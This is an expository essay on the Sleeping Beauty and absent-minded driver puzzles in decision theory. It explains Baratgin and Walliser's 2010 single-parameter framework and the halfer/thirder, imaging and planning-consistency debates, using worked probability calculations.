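# Baratgin and Walliser on Sleeping Beauty and the Absent-Minded Driver

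## What are the two puzzles, and what did Baratgin and Walliser claim about them?

Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver are two puzzles about rational agents who forget. In the first, a woman wakes without knowing what day it is and has to say how likely it is that a coin landed heads. In the second, a man driving home comes to an exit, cannot tell whether he has already passed one like it, and has to decide whether to turn off. In *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver*, Baratgin and Walliser (2010) put both puzzles into a single probability framework and concluded that the driver puzzle supports one of the two standard answers to Sleeping Beauty.

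### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker named the puzzle after seeing examples of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) made it famous. The set-up, with the days filled in, is as follows.

On Sunday some researchers explain the whole experiment to Beauty, who believes them, and then put her to sleep. A fair coin decides what they do next. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. All the wakings feel the same to her, and at first nobody tells her the day. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes? (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability.)

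Elga specifies that the drug resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she first fell asleep. He adds that the drug need not exist, as long as Beauty believes the experiment works this way. On Monday she has not yet taken it, so her memory is intact, but she cannot rule out that it is Tuesday and that she has forgotten Monday.

Two answers have most of the support. *Thirders* hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3, and *halfers* hold that it should be 1/2. A quick argument for 1/3 counts wakings. In a thousand runs of the experiment, we would expect about 500 heads, which produce 500 wakings, and about 500 tails, which produce 1,000, so about a third of all wakings follow heads. Elga mentions this reasoning, but the argument he relies on doesn't require repeating the experiment.

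He starts from the three situations Beauty might be in when she opens her eyes:

- H1: the coin lands heads, and today is Monday;
- T1: the coin lands tails, and today is Monday;
- T2: the coin lands tails, and today is Tuesday.

T1 and T2 belong to the same course of events and differ only in where Beauty is within it. Each is what philosophers call a *centred possibility*, a possible course of events together with a position in it.

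Suppose that Beauty, on waking, learned that the coin had landed tails. She would then know that she was in T1 or T2. The two feel exactly alike to her, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so she would have no reason to favour either and should give them equal credence. Learning "tails" only rules out H1, so she would scale up her credences in T1 and T2 in proportion, a procedure known as *conditioning* or Bayesian updating. Since conditioning preserves the ratio between these credences, P(T1) = P(T2) must have held before she learned how the coin landed.

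The other half of the argument concerns when the researchers toss the coin. They wake Beauty on Monday whatever happens, so they could toss it before or after that waking. Elga holds that the timing should not affect her credence, so he supposes that they toss it afterwards. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she would know that she was in H1 if the fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, and in T1 if it will land tails. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2. By the same reasoning about ratios, P(H1) = P(T1).

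The three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3. H1 is the only one of the three cases in which the coin lands heads, so the credence in heads is also 1/3.

Elga admits that the result is strange. Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 when she wakes on Monday, although she has suffered no mental mishap and received no new information, by which Elga means evidence that rules out some possible course of events. She knew all along that she would wake. Elga explains that her position in time has become relevant to the coin's outcome. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that today is Monday, and 0 given that it is Tuesday, because after heads she sleeps through Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

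Elga acknowledges that the explanation conflicts with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. A weak form of the principle requires an agent to adopt now any credence she is certain she will hold tomorrow, provided that no new information and no mishap comes in between. On Sunday, Beauty can foresee that she will have credence 1/3 the next day, yet she keeps to 1/2. Elga takes Sleeping Beauty to be a counterexample to the principle, but a reader who trusts the principle more than the argument can equally take the conflict as a reason to doubt the argument.

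David Lewis, whose earlier work had supplied the framework of centred possibilities, defended 1/2 in a 2001 reply. Mandel (2014) presents both arguments in *Visual representation of rational belief revision*. Lewis begins with the rule that a person's credence in the outcome of a chance event should match its known chance, which for a fair coin is 1/2. He argues that Beauty learns nothing relevant to the coin when she wakes, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. He accepts Elga's claim that T1 and T2 are equally likely, so he assigns each a credence of 1/4, half of the 1/2 for tails.

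When the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, Elga and Lewis both have her condition on that information. She rules out T2 and divides her credence in H1 by the total credence that remains. Her new credence in H1 is (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2 for Elga and (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3 for Lewis.

| | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

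The 2/3 is the hardest part of Lewis's position to accept. If the researchers toss the coin after Monday's waking, a Beauty who follows Lewis and knows it is Monday is twice as confident of heads as of tails, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. According to Mandel, Lewis saw the appeal of Elga's argument but kept to his own because he found it more principled.

If Beauty updates by conditioning, her credence in heads cannot be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. Let *h* be her credence in heads on waking. If the two tails wakings are equally likely, each has credence (1 − *h*)/2, and conditioning on "it is Monday" takes her credence in heads from *h* to 2*h*/(1 + *h*). This is an increase for any *h* strictly between 0 and 1, because the news eliminates one of the ways for tails to be true and none of the ways for heads. Elga holds that her credence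 should be 1/2 after the news, which gives *h* = 1/3, while Lewis holds that it should be 1/2 before the news, which gives 2/3 afterwards.

Some halfers, known as *double halfers*, keep their credence in heads at 1/2 both on waking and after learning that it is Monday. *Lewisian halfers* follow Lewis in raising it to 2/3 when they learn that it is Monday. A double halfer who gives Tuesday any credence on waking cannot reach the Monday credence by conditioning and needs another rule of belief change.

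Mandel locates the disagreement between Elga and Lewis in how they treat the two tails wakings. Both wakings are certain to occur after tails, so on Elga's side each can be given the full 1/2 probability of tails. Adding the 1/2 for heads gives 3/2, and scaling the total back to 1 leaves 1/3 for each of the three wakings. On Lewis's side, the two tails wakings have to share a single 1/2, so the total is already 1 and no rescaling is needed.

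### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man who sits in a bar planning his trip home. To get home, he has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night at a motel at the end of the highway (payoff 1).

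The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this while he is still in the bar. He cannot plan to drive past the first exit and turn off at the second, because any instruction he gives himself will apply at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out outside help, such as a note on the dashboard.

This is a paradox because the driver's best plan seems to change on the way. He makes a plan in the bar (the planning stage), but when he is at an exit (the action stage), the same kind of reasoning appears to lead to a different plan. Yet his goals have not changed, and he always knew he would come to an exit.

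Game theorists describe such cases with *information sets*. An information set is a group of points in a decision problem that the agent cannot tell apart, though he knows he is at one of them. Each point has a history, which consists of the information sets the agent passed through to get there and what he did at each. A problem has *perfect recall* if the points within each information set all have the same history. Otherwise it has *imperfect recall*, which in plain terms means that the agent loses information he once had.

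In most cases of imperfect recall, someone forgets how a coin landed, say, or which of two moves he made at the start. The driver's case is odder, because he confuses two points that lie one after the other on the same path. Piccione and Rubinstein reserve the word *absentmindedness* for this. It need not involve a bad memory. A driver with a perfect mental picture of every junction might still fail to work out that he is at the seventeenth. An organisation can be in the same position if it has to send one simple instruction to many agents who act at different times.

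Beauty is also absentminded in this technical sense. If the coin lands tails, her path runs through Monday's waking and then Tuesday's, and she cannot tell them apart. But her problem also contains a coin toss and a third waking on a separate path, while the driver's has no chance event unless he introduces one himself. The driver also reaches the second exit only if he continues at the first, whereas nothing Beauty does affects whether she wakes on Tuesday.

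The two puzzles have been closely related from the start. In Example 5 of Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper, chance picks one of two branches. On one branch, the agent reaches a single decision point. On the other, he reaches a decision point and, if he continues, a second one. All three points lie in the same information set. If the agent always continues, the three points match H1, T1 and T2 exactly. Elga says in his first footnote that this is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and that Piccione and Rubinstein gave reasons for two different answers to it without choosing between them.

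Gerville-Réache (2014), in *Note sur le paradoxe du conducteur distrait (The Absent-Minded Driver)*, traces the driver paradox to a 1994 working paper and describes how discussion of it split in two soon after its publication. One line of work concerned the original problem, that a plan which is best in advance no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. The other concerned what an agent in that situation should believe, and it grew into the much larger literature on Sleeping Beauty. Gerville-Réache lists Baratgin and Walliser among the researchers who kept trying to resolve the driver paradox after 1997, and connects their work in particular with Sleeping Beauty.

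### The 2010 article

The article is eight pages long and appeared in the journal *Theory and Decision*, and a working-paper version dates from 2009. Jean Baratgin, then affiliated with the Institut Jean-Nicod in Paris and the École Polytechnique de Montréal, studies how people revise probabilities. Bernard Walliser, of the Paris School of Economics, had earlier asked with Denis Zwirn whether principles of rationality can justify Bayes' rule.

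Baratgin and Walliser make three claims. The first is that Elga's and Lewis's answers differ only in one parameter of Beauty's prior probabilities, the ones she holds before updating. If so, halfers and thirders can agree on the rest of the probability structure, and neither side need accuse the other of a calculation error.

Their second claim is about what could justify one setting of the parameter over the other. Reading Beauty as "fuzzy-minded", in their terms, supports Elga, while reading her as "blank-minded" supports Lewis, and they find the fuzzy-minded reading more natural. This is a judgement about how best to understand the story, which is weaker than a proof, so someone who finds the blank-minded reading more natural can accept the whole framework and remain a halfer.

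Much therefore depends on the third claim, that the absent-minded driver, reinterpreted within the same framework, supports Elga's solution. This support would come from a separate problem with payoffs, where a wrong belief can reduce the driver's payoff. The claim is also the most open to challenge. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, treats the driver problem as a version of Sleeping Beauty combined with an unstable decision problem, and finds that its solution depends partly on whether one is already a halfer or a thirder. If one must take a side on Sleeping Beauty before solving the driver problem, it is not obvious how the driver problem could settle which side is right.

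## Which principles of belief change give one third, and which give one half?

Lewis defends 1/2 because, he argues, Beauty learns nothing relevant to the coin when she wakes. Baratgin and Walliser discuss the general principle behind this argument as *no news, no change*, meaning that beliefs should stay the same when no relevant information arrives. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, point out that it follows from several earlier rules. Under Teller's *strict conditionalization* (1973), a person conditions on whatever she has become certain of. Under Talbott's *temporal conditionalization* (1991), she updates in the Bayesian way if, and only if, she receives a new message. Under Walliser and Zwirn's *strong conservation principle* (2002), receiving a message that her prior probabilities already treat as known must leave those probabilities unchanged. Conditioning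 satisfies this last principle automatically, because dividing by the message's prior probability, which is 1, changes nothing.

These rules cannot settle Sleeping Beauty because they don't specify what counts as news. A thirder can accept the rule "no news, no change" and hold that Beauty gets news when she wakes. She knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once. She did not know that she would be awake *today*, because today could be Tuesday, and she sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands heads. A halfer replies that this has no bearing on how the coin landed.

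### Adding the day she sleeps through

Elga and Lewis both work with three centred possibilities, H1, T1 and T2, and Beauty is awake in all of them. To treat waking as a piece of information, one needs a possibility in which she is asleep:

- H2: the coin lands heads, and today is Tuesday.

Suppose that Beauty has prior probabilities for all four combinations of coin result and day, meaning the ones she would assign before taking account of being awake. The coin is fair, so heads and tails get 1/2 each. Elga and Lewis agree that the two tails days are equally likely, so T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. The only open question is how to divide the heads half between Monday and Tuesday. Let *g* be the prior probability that the day is Monday, given heads.

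| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | g/2 | (1 − g)/2 |
| Tails | 1/4 | 1/4 |

This layout is a reconstruction. It fits Baratgin and Walliser's statement that the two solutions differ by a single parameter of the prior, but their notation and derivation may differ.

When Beauty takes account of being awake, she rules out H2. The remaining probability is g/2 + 1/2, or (1 + g)/2, and conditioning gives

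P(heads | awake) = (g/2) ÷ ((1 + g)/2) = g/(1 + g).

If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, she rules out T2 as well. That leaves g/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so

P(heads | Monday) = (g/2) ÷ (g/2 + 1/4) = 2g/(1 + 2g).

| g | Prior probability of being awake | Heads, on waking | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Elga) | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 7/8 | 3/7 | 3/5 |
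| 1 (Lewis) | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The second column shows how *g* determines whether waking is news. If g = 1, Beauty's prior already makes it certain that she is awake, so waking is not news and her credences don't change. If g = 1/2, waking removes a quarter of the total probability, all of it from heads. Both sides can therefore accept conditioning and the principle "no news, no change" and still disagree about the coin.

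This also explains why Beauty's credence changes in Elga's account even though she receives no new information in his sense. Waking rules out one position within the heads course but no entire course of events, since H1 remains possible.

No single value of *g* gives both of the double halfer's credences, which require g = 1 on waking and g = 1/2 after Beauty learns "it is Monday". Suppose instead that the tails days need not have equal shares, and let *t* be Monday's share of the tails half. The waking credence is still g/(1 + g) and the Monday credence becomes g/(g + t), so both are 1/2 when g = t = 1. But Beauty then wakes up certain that it is Monday. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, calls this position *steadfast halfing* and objects that after tails she would be just as certain on Tuesday, and wrong.

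### Fuzzy-minded or blank-minded?

Baratgin and Walliser call Elga's Beauty "fuzzy-minded" and Lewis's "blank-minded". One interpretation is that the labels describe how she thinks about Tuesday if the coin lands heads and she sleeps through it. A fuzzy-minded Beauty has lost track of the day. Until she considers that she is awake, Monday and Tuesday seem equally likely to her however the coin landed, so g = 1/2. To a blank-minded Beauty, a day she sleeps through is a blank and not a position she could find herself in. She therefore assigns all of the 1/2 probability of heads to Monday, so g = 1.

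On this reading, there is a fairly good argument that the fuzzy-minded Beauty is more natural. A coin toss ordinarily has nothing to do with what day it is, and setting g = 1/2 keeps the two independent. Setting g = 1 makes the prior probability of Monday 3/4 and makes Tuesday imply tails. But only the fact that Beauty is awake connects the day with the coin, and she is not supposed to have used that fact yet. The halfer seems to have already used it in setting the prior.

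But it is unclear when Beauty would hold this prior. On Sunday she knows that it is Sunday, and by the time she is unsure what day it is, she is awake. A halfer can fairly ask what justifies giving any probability to a Tuesday on which she is asleep.

Schwarz answers that the probabilities can measure how strongly part of Beauty's evidence supports each possibility, whether or not she ever has that part alone. When she wakes, her evidence includes the set-up of the experiment, the fact that she is awake, and her lack of memories from after Sunday. The set-up alone supports the four combinations of coin and day equally. The fact that she is awake rules out H2 and leaves each of the others with probability 1/3. The philosopher Joel Pust denies that H2 can have positive probability, because he assumes that Beauty would be unconscious in it. Schwarz sees no need for that assumption, since Beauty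 might be dreaming.

Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* includes the sleeping day in the problem from the start by assuming that the experiment lasts two full days however the coin lands. A halfer can still doubt whether Beauty should regard each of those days as one she might be in, even though the assumption seems harmless as a description of the calendar.

Cian Dorr tried to avoid the doubt by changing the story so that Beauty does hold the prior. Ackermans (2026) describes the variant in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. The researchers wake Beauty on both days, whichever way the coin lands. After tails, the drug works as in the original. After heads, they give her a weaker drug, and on Tuesday her memory of Monday returns after a minute. During that minute, she should plausibly give each of the four possibilities 1/4. If no memory returns, she rules out H2 (heads and Tuesday), and her credence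 in heads drops to 1/3. Darren Bradley objected that in Dorr's variant Beauty may discover that she is in H2, but in the original she never can, because she sleeps through it.

Philosophers also disagree about which fact she should condition on. Horgan discusses an objection to thirders that uses a generalised problem, in which each scheduled waking takes place only with some probability *c*. If *c* is below 1, a Beauty who wakes learns that she is awake at least once during the experiment. The probability of this is *c* after heads and 2*c* − *c*² after tails, which gives her two chances to wake. If she conditions on it, her credence in heads is 1/(3 − *c*), which is near 1/3 when *c* is small and reaches 1/2 in the original problem, where *c* = 1. If she starts from g = 1/2 and conditions instead on being awake *today*, *c* cancels out and she always gets 1/3. The objection is that her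 answer should vary with *c*. Thirders need "awake today" to count as evidence beyond "awake at least once", so this is another form of the disagreement about news.

Baratgin and Walliser's judgement of naturalness is therefore reasonable, but it is unlikely to persuade a halfer who refuses to assign any prior probability to H2.

### Imaging instead of conditioning

Everything so far assumes that Beauty updates by conditioning. Cozic, in *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty*, drops this assumption to keep both Lewis's credence of 1/2 on waking and Elga's credence of 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday.

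Conditioning is replaced by *imaging*, a rule that Lewis had discussed in 1976. Conditioning distributes the probability of an excluded possibility among all the remaining possibilities in proportion to their probabilities, whereas imaging moves it to the most similar one. Suppose Beauty wakes with Lewis's credences of 1/2 in H1 and 1/4 in each of T1 and T2, and then learns that it is Monday, which rules out T2. The most similar remaining possibility is T1, in which the coin lands the same way on a different day. T2's 1/4 therefore moves to T1, which gives Beauty the double halfer's credences of 1/2 in H1 and 1/2 in T1.

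The result of imaging depends on Beauty's starting credences. A thirder who images on "it is Monday" moves T2's 1/3 to T1, which gives her 1/3 in heads and 2/3 in tails, not the 1/2 that Elga's argument began from. The result also depends on which possibilities are taken to resemble each other, so Cozic derives the double-halfer position "under natural assumptions" in the published version of *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty*.

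If Beauty also uses imaging when she first takes account of being awake, H2's probability moves to H1 and her credence in heads is 1/2 for every value of *g*, the parameter that separates Elga from Lewis. Milano and Perea find something similar in a model of the driver problem, where imaging makes the driver's best choice independent of how the probability of each journey is divided between its two time periods. So Baratgin and Walliser's diagnosis of the dispute holds only among people who update by conditioning.

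Cozic prefers imaging because of an argument by Walliser and Zwirn that conditioning suits revising beliefs about a fixed situation, while imaging suits a situation that has changed. Baratgin and Politzer (2010), in *Updating*, illustrate the difference with a basket of two bananas, two apples and a pear. A host picks a fruit at random and reports that it is not a banana. The basket has not changed, so conditioning applies and raises the chance that the fruit is a pear from 1/5 to 1/3. If the host had instead announced that somebody had removed the bananas, the listener would have to imagine a new basket and recalculate the chances. Both methods give 1/3 here, but they can give different answers in other cases.

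In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door to reveal a goat. The probability that the car is behind the contestant's door is still 1/3. Most people answer 1/2, and Baratgin and Politzer think this is because people treat the game as a new one with two doors.

When the researchers tell Beauty "it is Monday", they tell her where she already is in the experiment, without changing the experiment itself. By Baratgin and Politzer's distinction, this looks like learning about a fixed situation, which calls for conditioning. Cozic has a better case for the step from Sunday to waking, because time has passed and "today is Sunday" is no longer true.

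Even for waking, though, moving all of H2's probability to H1 has a strange consequence, as Ackermans shows with another example. You know that it is June but not the date, so you give all thirty days equal credence. Someone tosses a coin and hides the result. If it has landed heads and today is not June 1, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds pass and you are alive. Conditioning leaves one heads possibility and thirty tails possibilities, all equally likely, so your credence in heads should be 1/31. A rule that moves all the probability of heads to June 1 would make you 50% confident that the coin landed heads and that today is June 1.

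### Is Lewis's position consistent?

Lewisian halfers keep conditioning for "it is Monday" and accept the 2/3 that results. Schwarz and Ackermans disagree about whether they can.

Schwarz's defence starts from *accuracy*, a score for how close a person's credences come to the truth. He uses "strictly proper" measures, which means that if you calculate expected scores using a given set of probabilities, that same set has the highest expected score. Conditioning is the update with the highest expected accuracy for an agent who never forgets and can always tell what time it is. But Beauty cannot count on remembering. Any way of updating she adopts on Sunday will produce one set of waking credences, which she will hold once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Its expected accuracy therefore depends on how we count the two tails instances.

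Schwarz averages the two tails scores. H1 gets a weight of 1/2, and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each, so the most accurate credences in expectation are Lewis's. If Beauty added the tails scores instead, all three wakings would have a weight of 1/2, and the best credences would be 1/3 each. Once she is awake, each possibility has a single continuation, and the best response to learning "it is Monday" is to condition on it, which gives heads a credence of 2/3.

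Schwarz averages scores rather than adding them for two main reasons. First, suppose a teleporter will create one copy of Fred if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. If scores are added, every copy should wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails. By the same logic, someone undecided about the Everettian interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which people frequently split, should grow ever more confident of it without relevant evidence. Second, if scores are positive, adding them can make it better to split into many people with wildly inaccurate beliefs than to remain one person with accurate ones.

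Schwarz nevertheless agrees with thirders that what Beauty knows on waking supports heads to degree 1/3. He thinks halfing is the best policy for someone at risk of forgetting, but that in a case like Beauty's the best policy can leave a person with beliefs that do not match her present evidence. This differs considerably from Lewis's argument, which rested entirely on the claim that Beauty's evidence had not changed.

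Ackermans attacks that original argument with a variant in which Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, before any waking. In the dream, she knows that she is dreaming and can reason normally. She has the same evidence as after waking, except that she lacks the information that the researchers wake her today. Lewis regards that information as irrelevant to the coin, so her credence in heads during the dream should be 1/2, as it was on Sunday.

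She dreams on Tuesday whichever way the coin lands, and she cannot tell in the dream which day it is, so she must give H2 some positive credence. Her credence in H1, *x*, is then less than 1/2. When she wakes and conditions, her credence in heads becomes x/(x + 1/2), which is also below 1/2 because *x* is. Lewis's own principles therefore give her a lower credence in heads than the 1/2 he defends.

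If *x* is g/2, Ackermans's formula becomes g/(1 + g). The dream adds a time at which Beauty actually holds the prior, which the framework lacked, and it forces *g* below 1. If we also assume that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely in the dream and that the day is independent of the coin, *x* is 1/4 and the waking credence is 1/3.

Lewisians could say that the dreaming Beauty should be sure it is Monday. That would preserve the 1/2 on waking, but "it is Monday" would then also give her no new information, and they would lose the 2/3. Their most plausible reply is that a Beauty who dreams is in a different situation from one who doesn't. Ackermans answers that a memory of having dreamt is no evidence about the coin. Anyone who wants 1/3 with dreams and 1/2 without them must therefore deny that the same relevant evidence permits the same credences. A Beauty who slept dreamlessly can also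 work out what she would have believed in a dream.

Schwarz denies that present evidence fixes what one should believe, so the dreaming argument has less force against that position. The argument also does not apply to Schwarz's version of the story, in which the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails. If Beauty were dreaming on Tuesday after heads, she would remember Monday, so she could rule out H2 whenever she had no such memory.

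Ackermans therefore objects to the averaging rule. In Lewis's version, Beauty's memory of Monday is erased whether the coin lands heads or tails, and after heads she next wakes on Wednesday. Schwarz's rule includes that Wednesday in the average, which gives 1/3. In Elga's version, which also erases her memory of Tuesday's waking, the rule gives 3/7. Intuitively, what she will remember on Wednesday should make no difference to what she believes on Monday. If tails led to a million wakings and Beauty learned the date at once on all but Monday and Tuesday, the rule would give her a credence of about 0.999998 in heads on waking on Monday.

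Ackermans suggests that halfers repair their position by averaging scores only over occasions that Beauty cannot tell apart. This restores 1/2 in all three versions of the story, though it still gives 1/3 if she dreams. But a Beauty who cares about accuracy should presumably also care how accurate she will be a little later on Monday, after the researchers have told her the day. When Ackermans gives both moments equal weight and uses the Brier measure, which adds up squared errors, the best waking credence in heads is about 0.42, rather than 1/2 or 1/3. Adding the scores instead of averaging them gives 1/3 whether or not Beauty looks ahead, but a thirder who uses this defense has to accept what Schwarz says about Fred and the splitting worlds.

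## Why does the driver's best plan stop looking best on the road?

The driver has to act on his beliefs, whereas Beauty only has to state hers. His uncertainty about which exit he has reached gives him a reason to abandon the plan he made in the bar, even when he has only two plans to choose from.

### Without randomising

If the driver cannot randomise, he can plan either to leave, which gets him 0 at the first exit, or to continue, which gets him 1 at the motel. His best plan is therefore to continue.

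Then he comes to an exit. His plan takes him past both exits, so Piccione and Rubinstein have him give a credence of 1/2 to being at each. Leaving would get him 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so he expects 2 from leaving. Continuing is still worth only 1, so he would rather leave.

But if he leaves whenever he sees an exit, he would have left at the first one and never reached the second. He must therefore be at the first exit, where leaving gets him 0, so he should continue after all, which makes the reasoning circular.

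Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles, since neither the driver's preferences nor his information has changed. The first is that a person who has chosen an optimal plan need not reconsider it unless his information or preferences change. This resembles "no news, no change", applied to plans instead of beliefs, and it supports continuing. The second is that a person should always do whatever maximises his expected payoff given his present beliefs, which supports leaving.

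### With a biased coin

Suppose the driver can randomise, for instance with a biased coin that he tosses afresh at each exit. Let *p* be the probability that he continues. He reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so in the bar he expects

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = p(4 − 3p).

The expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when p = 2/3. The coin improves on always continuing because it gives the driver a 2/9 chance of getting home.

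At an exit, let *a* be his credence that it is the first one. If it is, he faces the same journey as he did in the bar, worth p(4 − 3p). If it is the second, he gets home with probability 1 − p and reaches the motel with probability p, which is worth 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is therefore

a·p(4 − 3p) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

For a fixed *a*, the best *p* is (7a − 3)/(6a), or 0 if that is negative. It equals 2/3 only if a = 1, meaning he is certain he is at the first exit. Any doubt lowers it, because leaving is the best choice at the second exit.

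The driver has good reason to doubt his plan. In 300 trips with *p* = 2/3, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times, so the probability *a* that he is at the first exit is 3/5. The best *p* is then 1/3. Schwarz (2008) calculates in *The Absentminded Driver* that the driver now expects 9/5 from switching to 1/3 and only 8/5 from keeping 2/3. Yet if he used *p* = 1/3 for the whole trip, he would average 1, less than the 4/3 from his original plan.

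He would want to revise 1/3 too. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit less often, so *a* rises to 3/4 and the best *p* becomes 1/2. Repeating the calculation gives 5/12, then 11/24, and so on. Each new value is 2/3 minus half the previous one, and the values approach 4/9. This is the only plan he would not want to revise at an exit, but judged from the bar, it is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the best plan is worth.

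### Does the conflict depend on how he forms his beliefs?

The value a = 3/5 came from counting visits to each exit. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability *p*, so the first accounts for 1/(1 + *p*) of all visits. Piccione and Rubinstein call beliefs formed this way *consistent*.

Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that starts from whole journeys, and call beliefs formed by it *Z-consistent*. The driver divides the probability of each complete journey equally among the exits on it. With probability 1 − *p* he turns off at the first exit, and all of that probability goes to the first exit. With probability *p* he reaches both exits, and each gets half. The probability that he is at the first exit is then *a* = (1 − *p*) + *p*/2 = 1 − *p*/2. Piccione and Rubinstein use the counting rule, but they find both rules reasonable and have no firm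 view about which is right.

| | Consistent beliefs | Z-consistent beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that this is the first exit (a) | 1/(1 + p) | 1 − p/2 |
| Value of a if he planned p = 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| The p he would then prefer | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| The p he would not want to revise | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| What that plan is worth in the bar | 32/27 | 5/4 |

Under both rules, the driver wants to leave more often than he planned. If he doesn't randomise, the choice of rule makes no difference, because both give a = 1/2 when p = 1.

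The figures in the right-hand column rest on a contestable assumption. They are based on Z-consistent beliefs about where the driver is, but still take *p* as the probability that he will continue if this is the first exit. Schwarz argues that someone who divides up whole journeys should revise that probability too, and that the conflict then disappears.

All these calculations also treat the driver's past and future differently. When he considers a new *p*, he assumes he will use it at the second exit if he has yet to reach it. But he keeps the value of *a* he derived from his old plan, as if the new *p* did not affect how he got here. If he lets *a* change along with *p*, his answer changes to about 0.53, still below 2/3.

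### Choosing for one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox or inconsistency. Their reply rests on two requirements, which Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) set out in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*. First, a driver at one exit can decide only what he does there. Second, he knows that whatever reasoning is right at one exit must be right at the other. So he should treat his conduct at the other exit as fixed when he chooses, and his choice is acceptable only if it matches that conduct.

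Piccione and Rubinstein describe the same approach in their original paper, where they call it *modified multiself* consistency. The driver reasons as though a twin were in charge of the other exit. Suppose he expects the twin to continue with probability 2/3, so that a = 3/5. His two options are then worth:

- leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5;
- continuing: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

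Since leaving and continuing are equally good for him, he loses nothing by randomising between them and can keep to p = 2/3. No other value works, because his choice would not match the twin's. If he expected the twin to continue more than 2/3 of the time, he would want to leave for certain, and if he expected less, he would want to continue for certain.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan always passes this test, in any decision problem of this type. If the driver changes *p* slightly in the bar, he changes what he does at both exits, and the effect at each counts in proportion to how often he gets there. At the best plan, the two effects cancel out. A driver who counts visits gives the exits those same weights when he forms his beliefs on the road, so he finds that he gains nothing by changing what he does at "this" exit. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) reaches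 a similar result for a negotiator who responds to offers without knowing whether she has already faced one.

The result depends on counting visits. With Z-consistent beliefs, a = 2/3, so leaving is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3. The driver would again want to change his plan, this time to continuing for certain.

Even when the plan is still best on the road, its expected value changes, from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an exit. Before setting out, the driver would therefore consider 4/3 fair compensation for giving up the trip, but once on the road he would refuse it. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue that such changes are harmless. They describe a passenger in a car that continues past each of two exits with probability 1/2. Before the trip, the passenger's probability of reaching the end of the highway is 1/4. At an exit it is 1/3, although the passenger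 has learned nothing new and cannot tell the exits apart.

Suppose someone offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. Buying it at the start loses $5 on average, while buying it at an exit seems to gain about $3.33. But a passenger who buys at every exit gets two tickets whenever the car passes the first exit, as it does on every trip where the tickets win. This policy gains $5 per trip on average, which the passenger can work out before setting out. "Buy at every exit, but not at the start" is therefore the best plan from the beginning, and the passenger never has to abandon it. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), Rabinowicz similarly concludes that the driver does evaluate his strategies differently on the road, but that this only seems to threaten inconsistency.

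### Should his two choices vary together?

This reply's weak point is its assumption that the driver can change what he does at this exit without changing what he does at the other. Milano and Perea object that the two decision makers are one person at two times, with the same evidence and the same way of reasoning. If he finds a good argument for leaving at this exit, he would find it at the other one too.

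Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) make a similar point in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics. Aumann and colleagues had said that the driver would need a "mysterious psychic process" to control his action at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that it is just as mysterious why he should regard a change of mind now as a one-off rather than as evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

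Both sides have a point, because the driver's choice at the first exit does not cause his choice at the second but is very good evidence of it. So whether he can treat the other choice as fixed depends on whether a decision should consider only what an act causes or also what it is evidence of.

Schwarz raises a further difficulty. If the driver is sure that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, every option at this one has an expected payoff of 8/5, so he has no reason to choose 2/3 over any other probability. But he would have no more reason to choose it at the other exit, so it is unclear how he could be sure that he does. He could be sure if he remembered his plan and kept to it, but then his choice comes from the plan, and his reasoning at the exit only confirms it.

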